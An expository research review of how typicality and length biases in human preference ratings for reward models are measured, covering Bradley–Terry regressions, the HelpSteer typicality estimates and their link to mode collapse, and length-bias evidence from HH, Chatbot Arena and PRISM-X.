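# Measuring typicality and length biases in human preference ratings used to train reward models

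## Preference ratings and the coefficients that measure bias in them

A reward model scores how good a language model's responses are. Developers fit it to the judgements of annotators, who may be crowd workers or experts. The annotators read responses to a prompt and record which one is better, or how good each one is. Developers then train the language model to give responses that score higher. The language model therefore learns to produce whatever annotators reward, including properties nobody asked them to reward.

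Typicality (how familiar a text is) and length are two properties suspected of biasing preference ratings. Researchers run a regression on the recorded judgements to estimate how strongly each property is associated with a response being preferred. They use the same kind of data and much the same equation, but disagree about what the coefficients mean. Some think annotators favour familiar text, and others think they favour longer text. A third view is that the coefficients mostly reflect quality, because good answers tend to be fuller and better written than bad ones.

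### How judgements become data

Annotators can rate responses one at a time or compare them side by side. Single responses are scored on a fixed scale; the dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024) has scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In a side-by-side comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, often also grading how much better it is. The scales for these comparisons differ in whether they allow a tie. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a middle option for "about the same" and the eight-point scale behind early Claude models, which has no middle option and so forces a choice.

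Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses, because two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable. Annotators first rated each response, then chose among six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but a seventh option covered pairs in which neither response was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. They then excluded the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely (about 10% of tasks) and those whose average rounded to zero (22% of the samples).

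The people who build a preference dataset have already made several decisions about what counts as a preference before they publish its pairs (two responses, one marked as better). Analysts then make more, including how to treat ties. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and dropped all ties. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a tie as half a win for each side.

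### From judgements to a reward model

The usual reward model is a language model with one extra layer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical build: the developers took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and added a layer that turns its internal state at the last token of a response into a single number. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.) To fit that number to side-by-side choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

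P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training reduces the sum over all pairs of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

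The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions, so, as *HelpSteer2* points out, the scores can only compare responses to the same prompt. More importantly here, any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses helps lower the training loss, whatever the reason for the regularity. According to Lambert's lecture, the single score has to reflect helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, and the annotator's psychology and culture.

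Developers who have ratings of individual responses can instead train the model to predict those ratings by minimising squared error. Such a model can score verbosity separately from helpfulness, whereas the Bradley–Terry form has no separate term for verbosity.

### Adding typicality and length to the equation

Nobody needs to train a reward model to look for these biases. A logistic regression on the preference pairs will do. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and in a Bradley–Terry model it equals the difference between the two scores. Splitting that difference into parts gives

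logit P(A beats B) = quality difference + α × (typicality difference) + λ × (length difference)

Every difference is A minus B. The quality difference is how much better A serves the request, measured in log-odds. The typicality weight α is the change in the log-odds that a rater prefers A for each unit by which A is more typical than B, and the length coefficient λ is the change for each unit by which A is longer. If α and λ are both zero, the log-odds depend only on the quality difference.

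A dataset has no column for quality, the first term, so every estimate of α or λ depends on what the analyst uses in its place. Datasets do have columns for length, and anyone with a base model (a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on human preferences) can compute typicality.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which brought typicality bias into this debate, uses correctness ratings to separate that bias from true usefulness. It models the reward of a response as its true usefulness, plus α times its log-probability under a base model, plus a noise term that depends on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the noise. If the two responses also have the same correctness rating, the analysis treats their true usefulness as equal, so only typicality is left to explain which one annotators found more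 helpful. This works only as far as correctness captures everything useful about a response. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or in how closely they address the question, and if clearer answers also tend to be more typical, α includes part of the effect of clarity.

Arena studies, which analyse votes from public comparison sites, instead give each language model its own strength and use the difference in strength as a proxy for the difference in quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena, adding length and three formatting features to the regression that ranks the models. According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard has shown results with this "style control" by default since May 2025. The proxy is also coarse, because each model has one strength for all prompts, although it answers some far better than others. If a model's longer answers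 are also its better ones, λ will include the quality differences that its strength doesn't capture.

The method predates the arenas. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fitted a model to human choices between summaries, using the system that wrote each one and the ratio of their lengths as predictors, then set the length term to zero to estimate preferences controlled for length.

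### What counts as typical

Typicality here means how probable a response is under a base model, and it serves as a stand-in for how familiar the text seems to a reader. A base model produces text token by token, so the log-probability of a whole response is a sum:

log p(response) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

Each term in the summed log-likelihood is a token's log-probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. No term can be above zero, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The sum therefore largely measures length, and longer responses tend to score lower. For example, if every token has a probability of one half, the sum is about −69 for a 100-token response and −139 for a 200-token response. The longer response is rated far less typical, even though the base model assigns the same probability to each token in both.

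The per-token log-likelihood divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives both responses −0.69. Work on summarisation such as *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021) also describes intermediate corrections, which divide the sum by the length raised to some power. A power of 0 leaves the sum as it is, and a power of 1 gives the average. The choice changes what α means. *Verbalized Sampling* states its theory with the log-probability of the whole response but estimates α with the per-token average, so the two α's are in different units.

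The measure also depends on the base model, because models trained on different text assign different probabilities. No model's training text matches what a particular annotator has read.

In the preference literature, "more typical" means "more probable", with no upper limit. The "typical set" in information theory is different. It consists of sequences whose average log-probability is close to what the source produces on average, so a sequence can be too probable to belong. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but this occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts and is not in the typical set. An ordinary sequence has around 90 heads and 10 tails. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) uses biased coins to introduce the same gap between the most probable output and typical ones in language models, and reports prompts for which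 the most probable output of the base model LLaMA-7B is an empty text.

### What counts as long

The studies measure length in several ways. The arena analyses count tokens, while others count characters. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, enters length into its preference models in units of 100 characters. Studies also differ in how they express the difference between two lengths. LMSYS gives the example of two pairs of responses that both differ by 20 tokens, one of 20 against 40 tokens and the other of 500 against 520. A reader would notice the first difference but probably miss the second.

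| Measure of the difference | 40 against 20 tokens | 520 against 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, A − B | 20 | 20 |
| Log ratio, log(A / B) | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Normalised difference, (A − B) / (A + B) | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The raw difference is the same for the two pairs. The log ratio, which the 2020 summarisation study used, and the normalised difference, which LMSYS chose, both depend on relative length. For responses of similar length, the normalised difference is about half the log ratio. It always stays between -1 and 1, so a pair with very different lengths affects the estimate less than it would with the log ratio.

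Most analysts then divide the differences by their standard deviation across all pairs, so that a coefficient refers to a difference of ordinary size in that dataset. This standardisation makes features comparable within a study, but not across studies. LMSYS found a length coefficient of 0.249 per standard deviation of the normalised difference. Zilinskas and colleagues found 8.3% higher odds of winning per standard deviation of the raw difference, which is a coefficient of about 0.08. The French team warns that its coefficients and those of LMSYS are not numerically comparable, and the two figures do not show that French voters care a third as much about length.

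### From a coefficient to a probability

Log-odds coefficients mean little to most readers until they are converted to probabilities. Raising e to the power of the coefficient times the size of the difference gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of winning change. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the probability of winning.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports an odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation of the typicality difference, from an estimated α of 0.57 on the HelpSteer dataset. If two responses are otherwise equal but one is more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that it is preferred rise from 1 to 1.42, which raises the probability from 50% to about 59%.

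- If A is one standard deviation more typical than B, its odds are 1.42 and its chance of winning is 1.42 / 2.42, or about 59%.
- If A is one standard deviation less typical, its odds are 1 / 1.42 = 0.70 and its chance is 0.70 / 1.70, or about 41%.

The paper reports the gap between the two, 17 percentage points, as the increase in win probability. The 41% and 59% describe the same pair, since one response's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. It is therefore also fair to compare the more typical response's 59% with an even chance of 50%, which gives a smaller increase of about 9 points.

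The same odds ratio applies at any baseline win rate, but the gain in percentage points depends on that rate. A response that would win 80% of the time on quality alone has odds of 4; multiplying by 1.42 gives odds of 5.68, or 85%, a gain of only 5 points. The odds ratio also depends on how much the responses in a dataset differ. An α of 0.57 and an odds ratio of 1.42 together imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 in the per-token log-likelihood difference. In a dataset with twice that spread, the same α would produce an odds ratio of about 2.0, even if annotators reacted to typicality in the same way.

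### Association, effect and bias

If the regression gives a positive λ much larger than its standard error, length is at least associated with preference in the collected pairs, meaning that the longer response wins more often than the other terms in the equation predict.

A causal claim is stronger. It means that annotators would be more likely to choose a response if it were made longer and nothing else changed. The regression supports this only if it includes every confounder, meaning every property linked to both length and the judgement. For example, LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, a worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Zilinskas and colleagues say that their own length coefficient may reflect completeness as well as length, and that separating the two would take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. One such experiment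 could use counterfactual pairs, each consisting of a response and a rewritten version meant to differ only in length. But the longer version still needs extra words, and padding an answer is a different treatment from elaborating on it.

Controlling for length can also remove part of a real difference in quality. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which studies an AI judge rather than human annotators, estimates what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length. It treats length as a mediator, meaning a variable through which the model affects the verdict. If a stronger model wins partly because it covers more material, which takes more words, then holding length equal removes some of that advantage.

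Calling an effect a bias means judging that the person who asked for the ratings would not endorse it, and no regression can settle that. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to count incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones, so a preference for longer answers that comes from completeness is what they asked for. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators had to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge how well the summary used it, so preferring a summary just because it was longer would break the instructions. Whether a preference for typical text is a bias also depends on what the ratings are for. A preference for familiar phrasing may be welcome in ratings of safety notices but is probably unwelcome in ratings of short stories.

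## The case that annotators favour typical text

A base model can answer an open request in many ways, but after training on human preferences it often repeats a few answers, which researchers call mode collapse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. Researchers had mostly attributed mode collapse to the training process, for example to reward models that can't represent varied tastes, or to optimisation that amplifies the majority's favourite. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to the ratings. They propose that annotators systematically prefer conventional text, so even a perfect reward model, perfectly optimised, would pass this preference on to the language model. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

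Their argument starts from older experiments in psychology and a regression on human ratings. A short derivation then connects the regression to mode collapse.

### Why readers might prefer familiar text

The best-known experiments concern mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them before. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc used twelve unfamiliar words that he presented as Turkish. Participants saw a word on a card and pronounced it after the experimenter. Two words never appeared, two appeared once, and the others appeared 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc rotated the words between these frequencies across groups of participants, so that differences in how pleasant the words sounded would not explain the results. He then told participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how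 good or bad each word's meaning was. Participants guessed more positive meanings for words they had seen more often. Zajonc found a similar pattern with Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces.

In Zajonc's design, unlike in preference datasets, the experimenter set how familiar each word would be and kept the word itself the same, so familiarity must have caused the difference in ratings.

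A related idea, processing fluency, is that people judge material more favourably when it is easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true, although the colour was irrelevant to their truth. Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, by which easily recalled content seems more likely. They use schema congruity theory to predict that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

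These findings make a typicality bias plausible, but they don't show how large it would be in preference data. Annotators read whole paragraphs, with instructions about what to look for, and may correct for a first impression. A response's probability under a base model also only roughly indicates how often a particular person has read similar text.

### The regression on HelpSteer

In symbols, Zhang and colleagues' model of the reward is

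r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r_true its true usefulness, π_ref(y | x) its probability under the base model, and ε the noise term.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed ratings that separate usefulness from overall approval. They used HelpSteer, a dataset Nvidia released in 2023, which contains about 37,000 responses to some 10,000 prompts, with up to four responses per prompt (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). The prompts cover tasks such as summarising, rewriting, answering questions and brainstorming. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on the five attributes that *HelpSteer2* later kept, including helpfulness and correctness. Zhang and colleagues treat the correctness score as true usefulness and the helpfulness score as the final reward.

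The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Form pairs of responses from the training set that answer the same prompt and have the same correctness score. This gives 6,874 pairs.
2. Compute the per-token log-likelihood of each response under a base model. Zhang and colleagues did this twice, with Llama 3.1 405B Base and with GLM 4.5 Base.
3. Subtract one response's value from the other's.
4. Record which response has the higher helpfulness score.
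5. Fit a Bradley–Terry regression in which the difference from step 3 predicts the winner from step 4. The coefficient on the difference is the estimate of α.

The estimate is 0.569 with Llama (standard error 0.073) and 0.649 with GLM (standard error 0.072), or about eight and nine standard errors from zero. The standard errors are cluster-robust, meaning that they allow for groups of related pairs.

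To see what 0.569 means, suppose one response averages −1.2 per token and the other −1.7. The difference of 0.5 adds 0.28 to the log-odds, which gives the more typical response a 57% chance of having the higher helpfulness score.

This is the strongest direct evidence for the typicality view. The comparison holds the prompt fixed, so it doesn't matter that some prompts attract more predictable answers. It also removes differences in rated correctness, the most obvious reason for preferring one answer to another. Two base models from different developers give similar estimates, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model.

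However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the winner in each pair from separate helpfulness scores for the two responses; no annotator chose between them directly. A score of 3 against 2 counts the same as 4 against 0. Pairs with equal scores have no winner, so the estimate describes only pairs with different scores. The regression also has no term for length, and responses were matched on correctness using the annotators' own ratings.

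### The same regression on all the pairs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 28,283 pairs, including those whose correctness scores differ. They added the difference in correctness as a second predictor instead of matching on correctness. The estimates of α fell to 0.456 with Llama and 0.489 with GLM, which they describe as similar but slightly smaller effects.

The odds ratios point the other way. They rose from 1.42 to 1.80 with Llama and from 1.47 to 1.83 with GLM. Both sets of numbers can be right because α refers to one unit of per-token log-likelihood, while the odds ratio refers to one standard deviation, and the standard deviation isn't the same in the two sets of pairs. Rearranging the formula for the odds ratio gives

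standard deviation = log(odds ratio) / α

With Llama, this is the 0.62 already found for the matched pairs, but 0.588 / 0.456 = 1.29 for the full set.

| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 matched | 0.569 (0.073) | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted | 0.456 (0.048) | 1.80 | 1.29 |
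| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 matched | 0.649 (0.072) | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted | 0.489 (0.048) | 1.83 | 1.24 |

The two responses in a pair therefore differ about twice as much in typicality in the full set. This is probably because responses with the same correctness score tend to be similar in other ways too, while the full set also pairs good answers with very bad ones.

For a given difference in typicality, the full set shows a weaker preference. A difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds that the more typical response wins by 1.42 in the matched pairs but by only about 1.3 in the full set. However, an ordinary difference in the full set is larger, at 1.29. It multiplies the odds by 1.80 and raises the more typical response's chance of winning to 64%, compared with 59% for an ordinary difference among the matched pairs. The 1.80 is therefore not evidence that annotators respond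 more strongly to typicality when correctness varies. It does suggest that typicality separates winners from losers better in the full set, which matters to anyone training a reward model on all the pairs.

### From a preference to mode collapse

The next step is to work out what a language model learns from such a reward. In the standard form of this training, the model π maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

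The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution π\* by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by a constant Z that makes the results add up to one. The objective can then be rearranged into

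β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\* itself:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Substituting the reward with its typicality term splits the exponential into three factors. The factor containing ε is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears into the constant. The typicality factor is exp(α log π_ref / β), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the formula gives

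π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. If α is positive, γ exceeds 1 and the differences between those probabilities grow. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to produce the first. With γ = 2, the trained model is four times as likely to produce it, and with γ = 3, eight times. As γ grows without limit, the trained model comes to produce only the joke that was most probable under the base model. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) increases γ, as does a stronger bias (a larger α).

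This explains why loss of variety is most noticeable where many answers are about equally good. When one answer is clearly more useful, r_true determines which answer is preferred. For jokes, stories and simulated conversations, the answers are often nearly equal in usefulness, so a small preference for typical text can determine the choice.

### The unit problem

The typicality factor becomes a power of π_ref only if log π_ref is the log-probability of the whole response, but the regression estimated α for the per-token average.

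The difference is large. With β = 0.1, a common setting, and responses of 200 tokens, inserting the Llama estimate directly gives γ = 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7. But a change of one unit in the average is a change of 200 units in the sum, so the α for the sum is 0.57/200 = 0.00285, which gives γ = 1 + 0.00285/0.1, or about 1.03.

The table shows what each exponent does to four equally useful 200-token stories, taking only their probabilities relative to one another.

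| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| γ = 1.03 (converted) | 40.4% | 30.1% | 19.8% | 9.7% |
| γ = 6.7 (inserted directly) | 86.6% | 12.6% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

Direct insertion produces something close to mode collapse. After conversion, the four stories keep almost exactly the shares they started with.

The measured bias can still be harmful, because long responses can differ in probability far more than these four do. Suppose two kinds of 200-token story are equally useful, but one is 0.62 per token more typical. The typicality bonus is 0.57 × 0.62 = 0.35, and dividing by β gives 3.5, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the typical kind by e^3.5, or about 33. If the base model wrote both kinds equally often, the fully trained model would write the typical kind 97% of the time. Taken at face value, the estimate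 therefore predicts that a model will drop markedly unusual kinds of writing, but not that it will settle on a single story among several that are about equally probable.

The size of the correction depends on the response's length. For a 15-token coffee joke, the converted γ is about 1.38. For a one-token answer, such as the name of a US state, the sum and the average are the same, so γ remains 6.7. When candidate responses differ in length, no single γ describes the result, because each length has its own exponent.

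The argument needs only a positive α, since any positive value makes γ greater than 1. If α is positive when typicality is measured by the average, it is also positive for the sum when responses are equal in length, but it may not be when lengths differ. For example, a 100-token response averaging −1.0 has a sum of −100, while a 200-token response averaging −0.8 has a sum of −160, so the second is more typical by the average and less typical by the sum. Annotators who favour a high average could therefore appear to dislike a high sum on some sets of pairs.

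In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues also offer experimental support. The prompting method they test asks a model for several responses, with a probability for each, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. When asked directly to name a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time, but when asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a large collection of training text.

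These results show that preference-trained models can still produce much of the variety missing from their usual answers. They are little help in explaining why the variety disappeared, because a model that collapsed for another reason could respond to the new prompt in the same way. Zhang and colleagues accept that other stages of training contribute. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines one such stage, supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers without any preference ratings. The fine-tuned model's output could be less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. A loss of variety is therefore weak evidence of annotator bias.

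### Whether more typical is always better

The reward equation adds α times the text's log-likelihood, so a given increase in log-likelihood raises the reward by the same amount however predictable the text already is.

Earlier work on text generation found instead that average ratings rise with likelihood up to a point and then fall. Hugh Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, after asking 146 crowd workers to rate 100 sentences covering a wide range of likelihoods under a language model. The researchers call the fall the "likelihood trap". In *On the Probability–Quality Paradox in Language Generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) suggest that it occurs because people expect text to carry about as much information, measured as negative log-probability, as ordinary language does. Text with far less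 information is dull or repetitive, and text with far more is hard to follow. In quality ratings from several tasks, the better texts were closer to the expected amount than chance would predict. The typical set in information theory rests on the same idea.

As part of the psychological case for the typicality hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues cite Meyers-Levy and Tybout's *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (1989) for the claim that people readily accept what fits their expectations. In that paper's experiments, though, people gave the best evaluations to new products that differed moderately from what they expected of the category, and lower ones to products that matched their expectations fully or hardly at all.

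A curve changes the meaning of α. Suppose that annotators most like some per-token log-likelihood m, and that the reward falls by b times the squared distance from it. For two responses with values ℓ_A and ℓ_B, the difference in reward is then

2b × (m − average of ℓ_A and ℓ_B) × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

The expression multiplying (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) replaces α and varies from pair to pair. If m were −1, annotators would prefer the more typical response in a pair with ℓ values of −2.0 and −1.5, but the less typical one in a pair with values of −0.6 and −0.2. A straight-line regression fitted to a mixture of such pairs roughly averages these effects. Its α would be positive if most pairs lay in the range where preference rises with typicality, even if annotators penalised the most predictable text.

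Analysts could check this with the data Zhang and colleagues used, by adding a squared term or by fitting α separately to pairs with low and high average likelihood. The published regressions do neither. A flattening curve might explain why α is smaller in the full set, where the differences are wider, but so could imperfect adjustment for correctness.

The earlier studies don't show that HelpSteer includes text so probable that ratings begin to fall. Very probable text from a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned is often a repetitive loop, which assistants like those that wrote the HelpSteer responses seldom produce. The studies also measured likelihood and quality in other settings, so ratings from HelpSteer's annotators could peak at a different likelihood. A straight line may describe their ratings well enough over the range of text they saw.

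The derivation, however, extends the line beyond that range. In its limiting case, the model gives only its most probable response. This requires annotators to keep rewarding predictability, however extreme it becomes. They would have to reward even the empty texts that Yoshida found to be the most probable output for some prompts. If the true relationship is a curve, training would push the model towards m but no further. The model would still lose variety, especially its unusual responses, but the typicality bonus would no longer favour the most probable response.

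### Later versions and later use

Zhang and colleagues posted three versions of the preprint between 1 and 10 October 2025. The third version and the submission to the ICLR 2026 conference give the same estimates, to three decimal places, and the same derivation of γ. In both, they control only for correctness and link the per-token α to a theory about whole responses without first converting it. The preprint's limitations section covers how much computation the prompting method needs and the method's dependence on capable models, but not the regression. A passage on future work mentions that reward models can favour length and style, and points to methods for correcting these biases.

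The submission and the preprint both check base-model likelihoods against four preference datasets and report identical figures. The submission calls the result an agreement rate, while the preprint calls it a typicality bias rate, which might affect how readers interpret the evidence. The abstract for the ICML 2026 poster still describes typicality bias as a fundamental and pervasive cause of mode collapse, and mentions no new controls.

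Other researchers now cite the result as established. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* states that annotators tend to favour responses with higher base-model likelihood even when correctness is matched, and that a perfectly estimated reward can therefore preserve the bias. The first claim fairly summarises the HelpSteer regression if "correctness" means the score that annotators gave. The regression does not establish the second claim. A perfectly estimated reward would reproduce whatever annotators preferred, but this is a typicality bias only if they preferred those responses because they were typical, not because of some other merit that typical responses tend to have.

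## The case that annotators favour longer text

The HelpSteer regression has no term for length, so it can't rule out that annotators were rewarding longer answers. Researchers suspected a length bias, a tendency to choose the longer of two equally good responses, well before anyone proposed a typicality bias. The evidence ranges from simple counts to regressions that compare several responses to the same prompt.

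### How often the longer response wins

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset records which of two chatbot replies crowd workers preferred. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers preferred the longer reply in 58% of about 5,000 test pairs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model to raise a reward model's scores.) If neither length nor anything linked to it affected the choices, the figure would be close to 50%.

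Counting how often the longer response wins doesn't control for quality. A full answer that beats a one-line evasion adds as much to the 58% as a padded answer that beats a concise one. The count also gives a pair that differs by two words the same weight as a pair that differs by two hundred.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked at 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They take this as a sign of length bias in human labelling, but people directly judged the responses in only some of the datasets.

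| What decided which response won | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People's ratings, comparisons or votes | WebGPT comparisons, HelpSteer, Stanford Human Preferences, LMSYS arena votes |
| A language model or reward model | Two versions of UltraFeedback, Prometheus 2, ELIX, a set of outputs from a 1.4-billion-parameter model |
| Who wrote the text | A "golden" version of HH, HC3 |
| A mixture of other datasets | Preference 700K, PreMix, Combined |

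The "golden" version of HH replaces the chosen replies with text from GPT-4, so its winners may be longer only because GPT-4 writes at length. HC3 pairs human experts' answers with ChatGPT's and contains no preference votes. The mixtures can repeat pairs from the other datasets, and UltraFeedback appears twice. That leaves four purely human datasets, one of which consists of Reddit users' votes on comments, cast without rating instructions. Even in these four, a higher average length for winners doesn't necessarily mean that the longer response usually wins, because a few very long winners can raise the average.

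### Length in reward models

Two 2023 papers argued that reward models had come to rely on length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the HH dataset and used it to score 4,000 responses from a language model. The scores rose strongly with length. In their causal account, length is a confounder that distorts what the reward model learns about human intent. They give annotators' inclination towards longer text as one possible source of the problem.

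To remove the effect of length, Shen and colleagues trained two models together on the same human choices. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, received the original text. The other, with 560 million, received text with random noise added, which hid much of the meaning but left the length visible. They trained the two models' combined score to predict the choices, so the small model could account for whatever length alone explained. They then discarded the small model and used only the main model's scores.

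The reported correlation between length and score is weaker evidence about annotators than it may seem. Reward-model scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt, so a plot that pools many prompts can show a correlation even if annotators don't prefer longer responses. For example, prompts that call for long answers could happen to receive higher scores overall.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined the effect in the trained language model. In three settings, they found that most of the gain in reward during training came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. However, AI judges assessed that improvement, so the result is better evidence about those judges' preferences than about annotators' preferences.

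Always picking the longer reply in HH matches the human choice 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained two ordinary reward models on HH, one from the language model Qwen2.5-7B and one from Gemma2-9B, which were right on about 70% and 66% of the test pairs. Choosing by length alone therefore achieves 8 of the roughly 20 percentage points by which the Qwen model beats chance, and half of the Gemma model's 16. The reward models don't necessarily get that share of their accuracy from length, since they could identify many of the same winners from the content of the replies.

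Hu and colleagues tested ten published reward models more directly. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions with a request for brevity, with a request for detail, and with neither. All ten models gave the brief answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. Asking for detail adds content as well as words, so the test doesn't show that padding alone would raise the scores.

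### Regressions on human votes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides an early estimate of the effect of length, based directly on people's choices. The model trained on human feedback tended to write longer summaries than the human-written references. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate against those references by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%, so length explained a minority of its advantage. To limit the effect of length, the study used only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, so its estimate covers a narrow range of lengths.

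Chatbot Arena's responses vary much more. LMSYS estimated the coefficients on length and formatting (counts of headings, bold text and lists) together with the strengths of the language models. Estimating these together matters because a model that always writes long answers could win because of its strength or its length. The regression can separate the two only because the difference in length between a model's answers and its opponents' varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long, the estimated length coefficient, λ, increases.

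The length coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28 per standard deviation, which raises an even chance to 56%. The formatting coefficients were only about 0.02 to 0.03, so length was by far the most important of the four features. Adjusting for all four moved the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The default leaderboard now includes this adjustment, so its ranking estimates which models would win if responses matched in length and formatting.

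The Compar:IA regression points in the same direction, though both arena estimates rely on one strength per model as a coarse proxy for quality.

### Four responses to the same prompt

*PRISM-X* offers a closer comparison. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, wrote a prompt in each of four rounds, saw a response from each of four models and picked their favourite. One of the models was an off-the-shelf Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had fine-tuned the other two on ratings from an earlier study, PRISM, one on everyone's ratings together and the other with further adaptation to each individual.

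Each extra 100 characters in the first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of that response being the favourite. Among four otherwise equal responses, one with an extra 100 characters would have about a 34% chance of being the favourite, rather than 25%. The researchers used the first response because the direction of cause is unclear later in a conversation, when people may prefer a model because it writes more or may talk longer with a model they already prefer.

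The supplement compares the models' odds of being the favourite before and after adding length to the regression. All odds are relative to the off-the-shelf model.

| Model | Average first response | Odds ratio without length | Odds ratio with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 355 characters | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuned and adapted to the individual | 355 characters | 1.46 | 1.14 |
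| Given a description of the participant | 262 characters | 0.80 | 0.98 |

(The 355 characters is a joint average for the two fine-tuned models. The off-the-shelf model averaged 306.)

Length accounts for nearly all of the first model's advantage and nearly all of the disadvantage of the model with the description. The first model's adjusted odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with no remaining advantage. At an odds ratio of 1.57 per 100 characters, being 49 characters longer predicts a ratio of 1.25 for the first model, and being 44 characters shorter predicts 0.82 for the other. These are close to the unadjusted ratios of 1.31 and 0.80.

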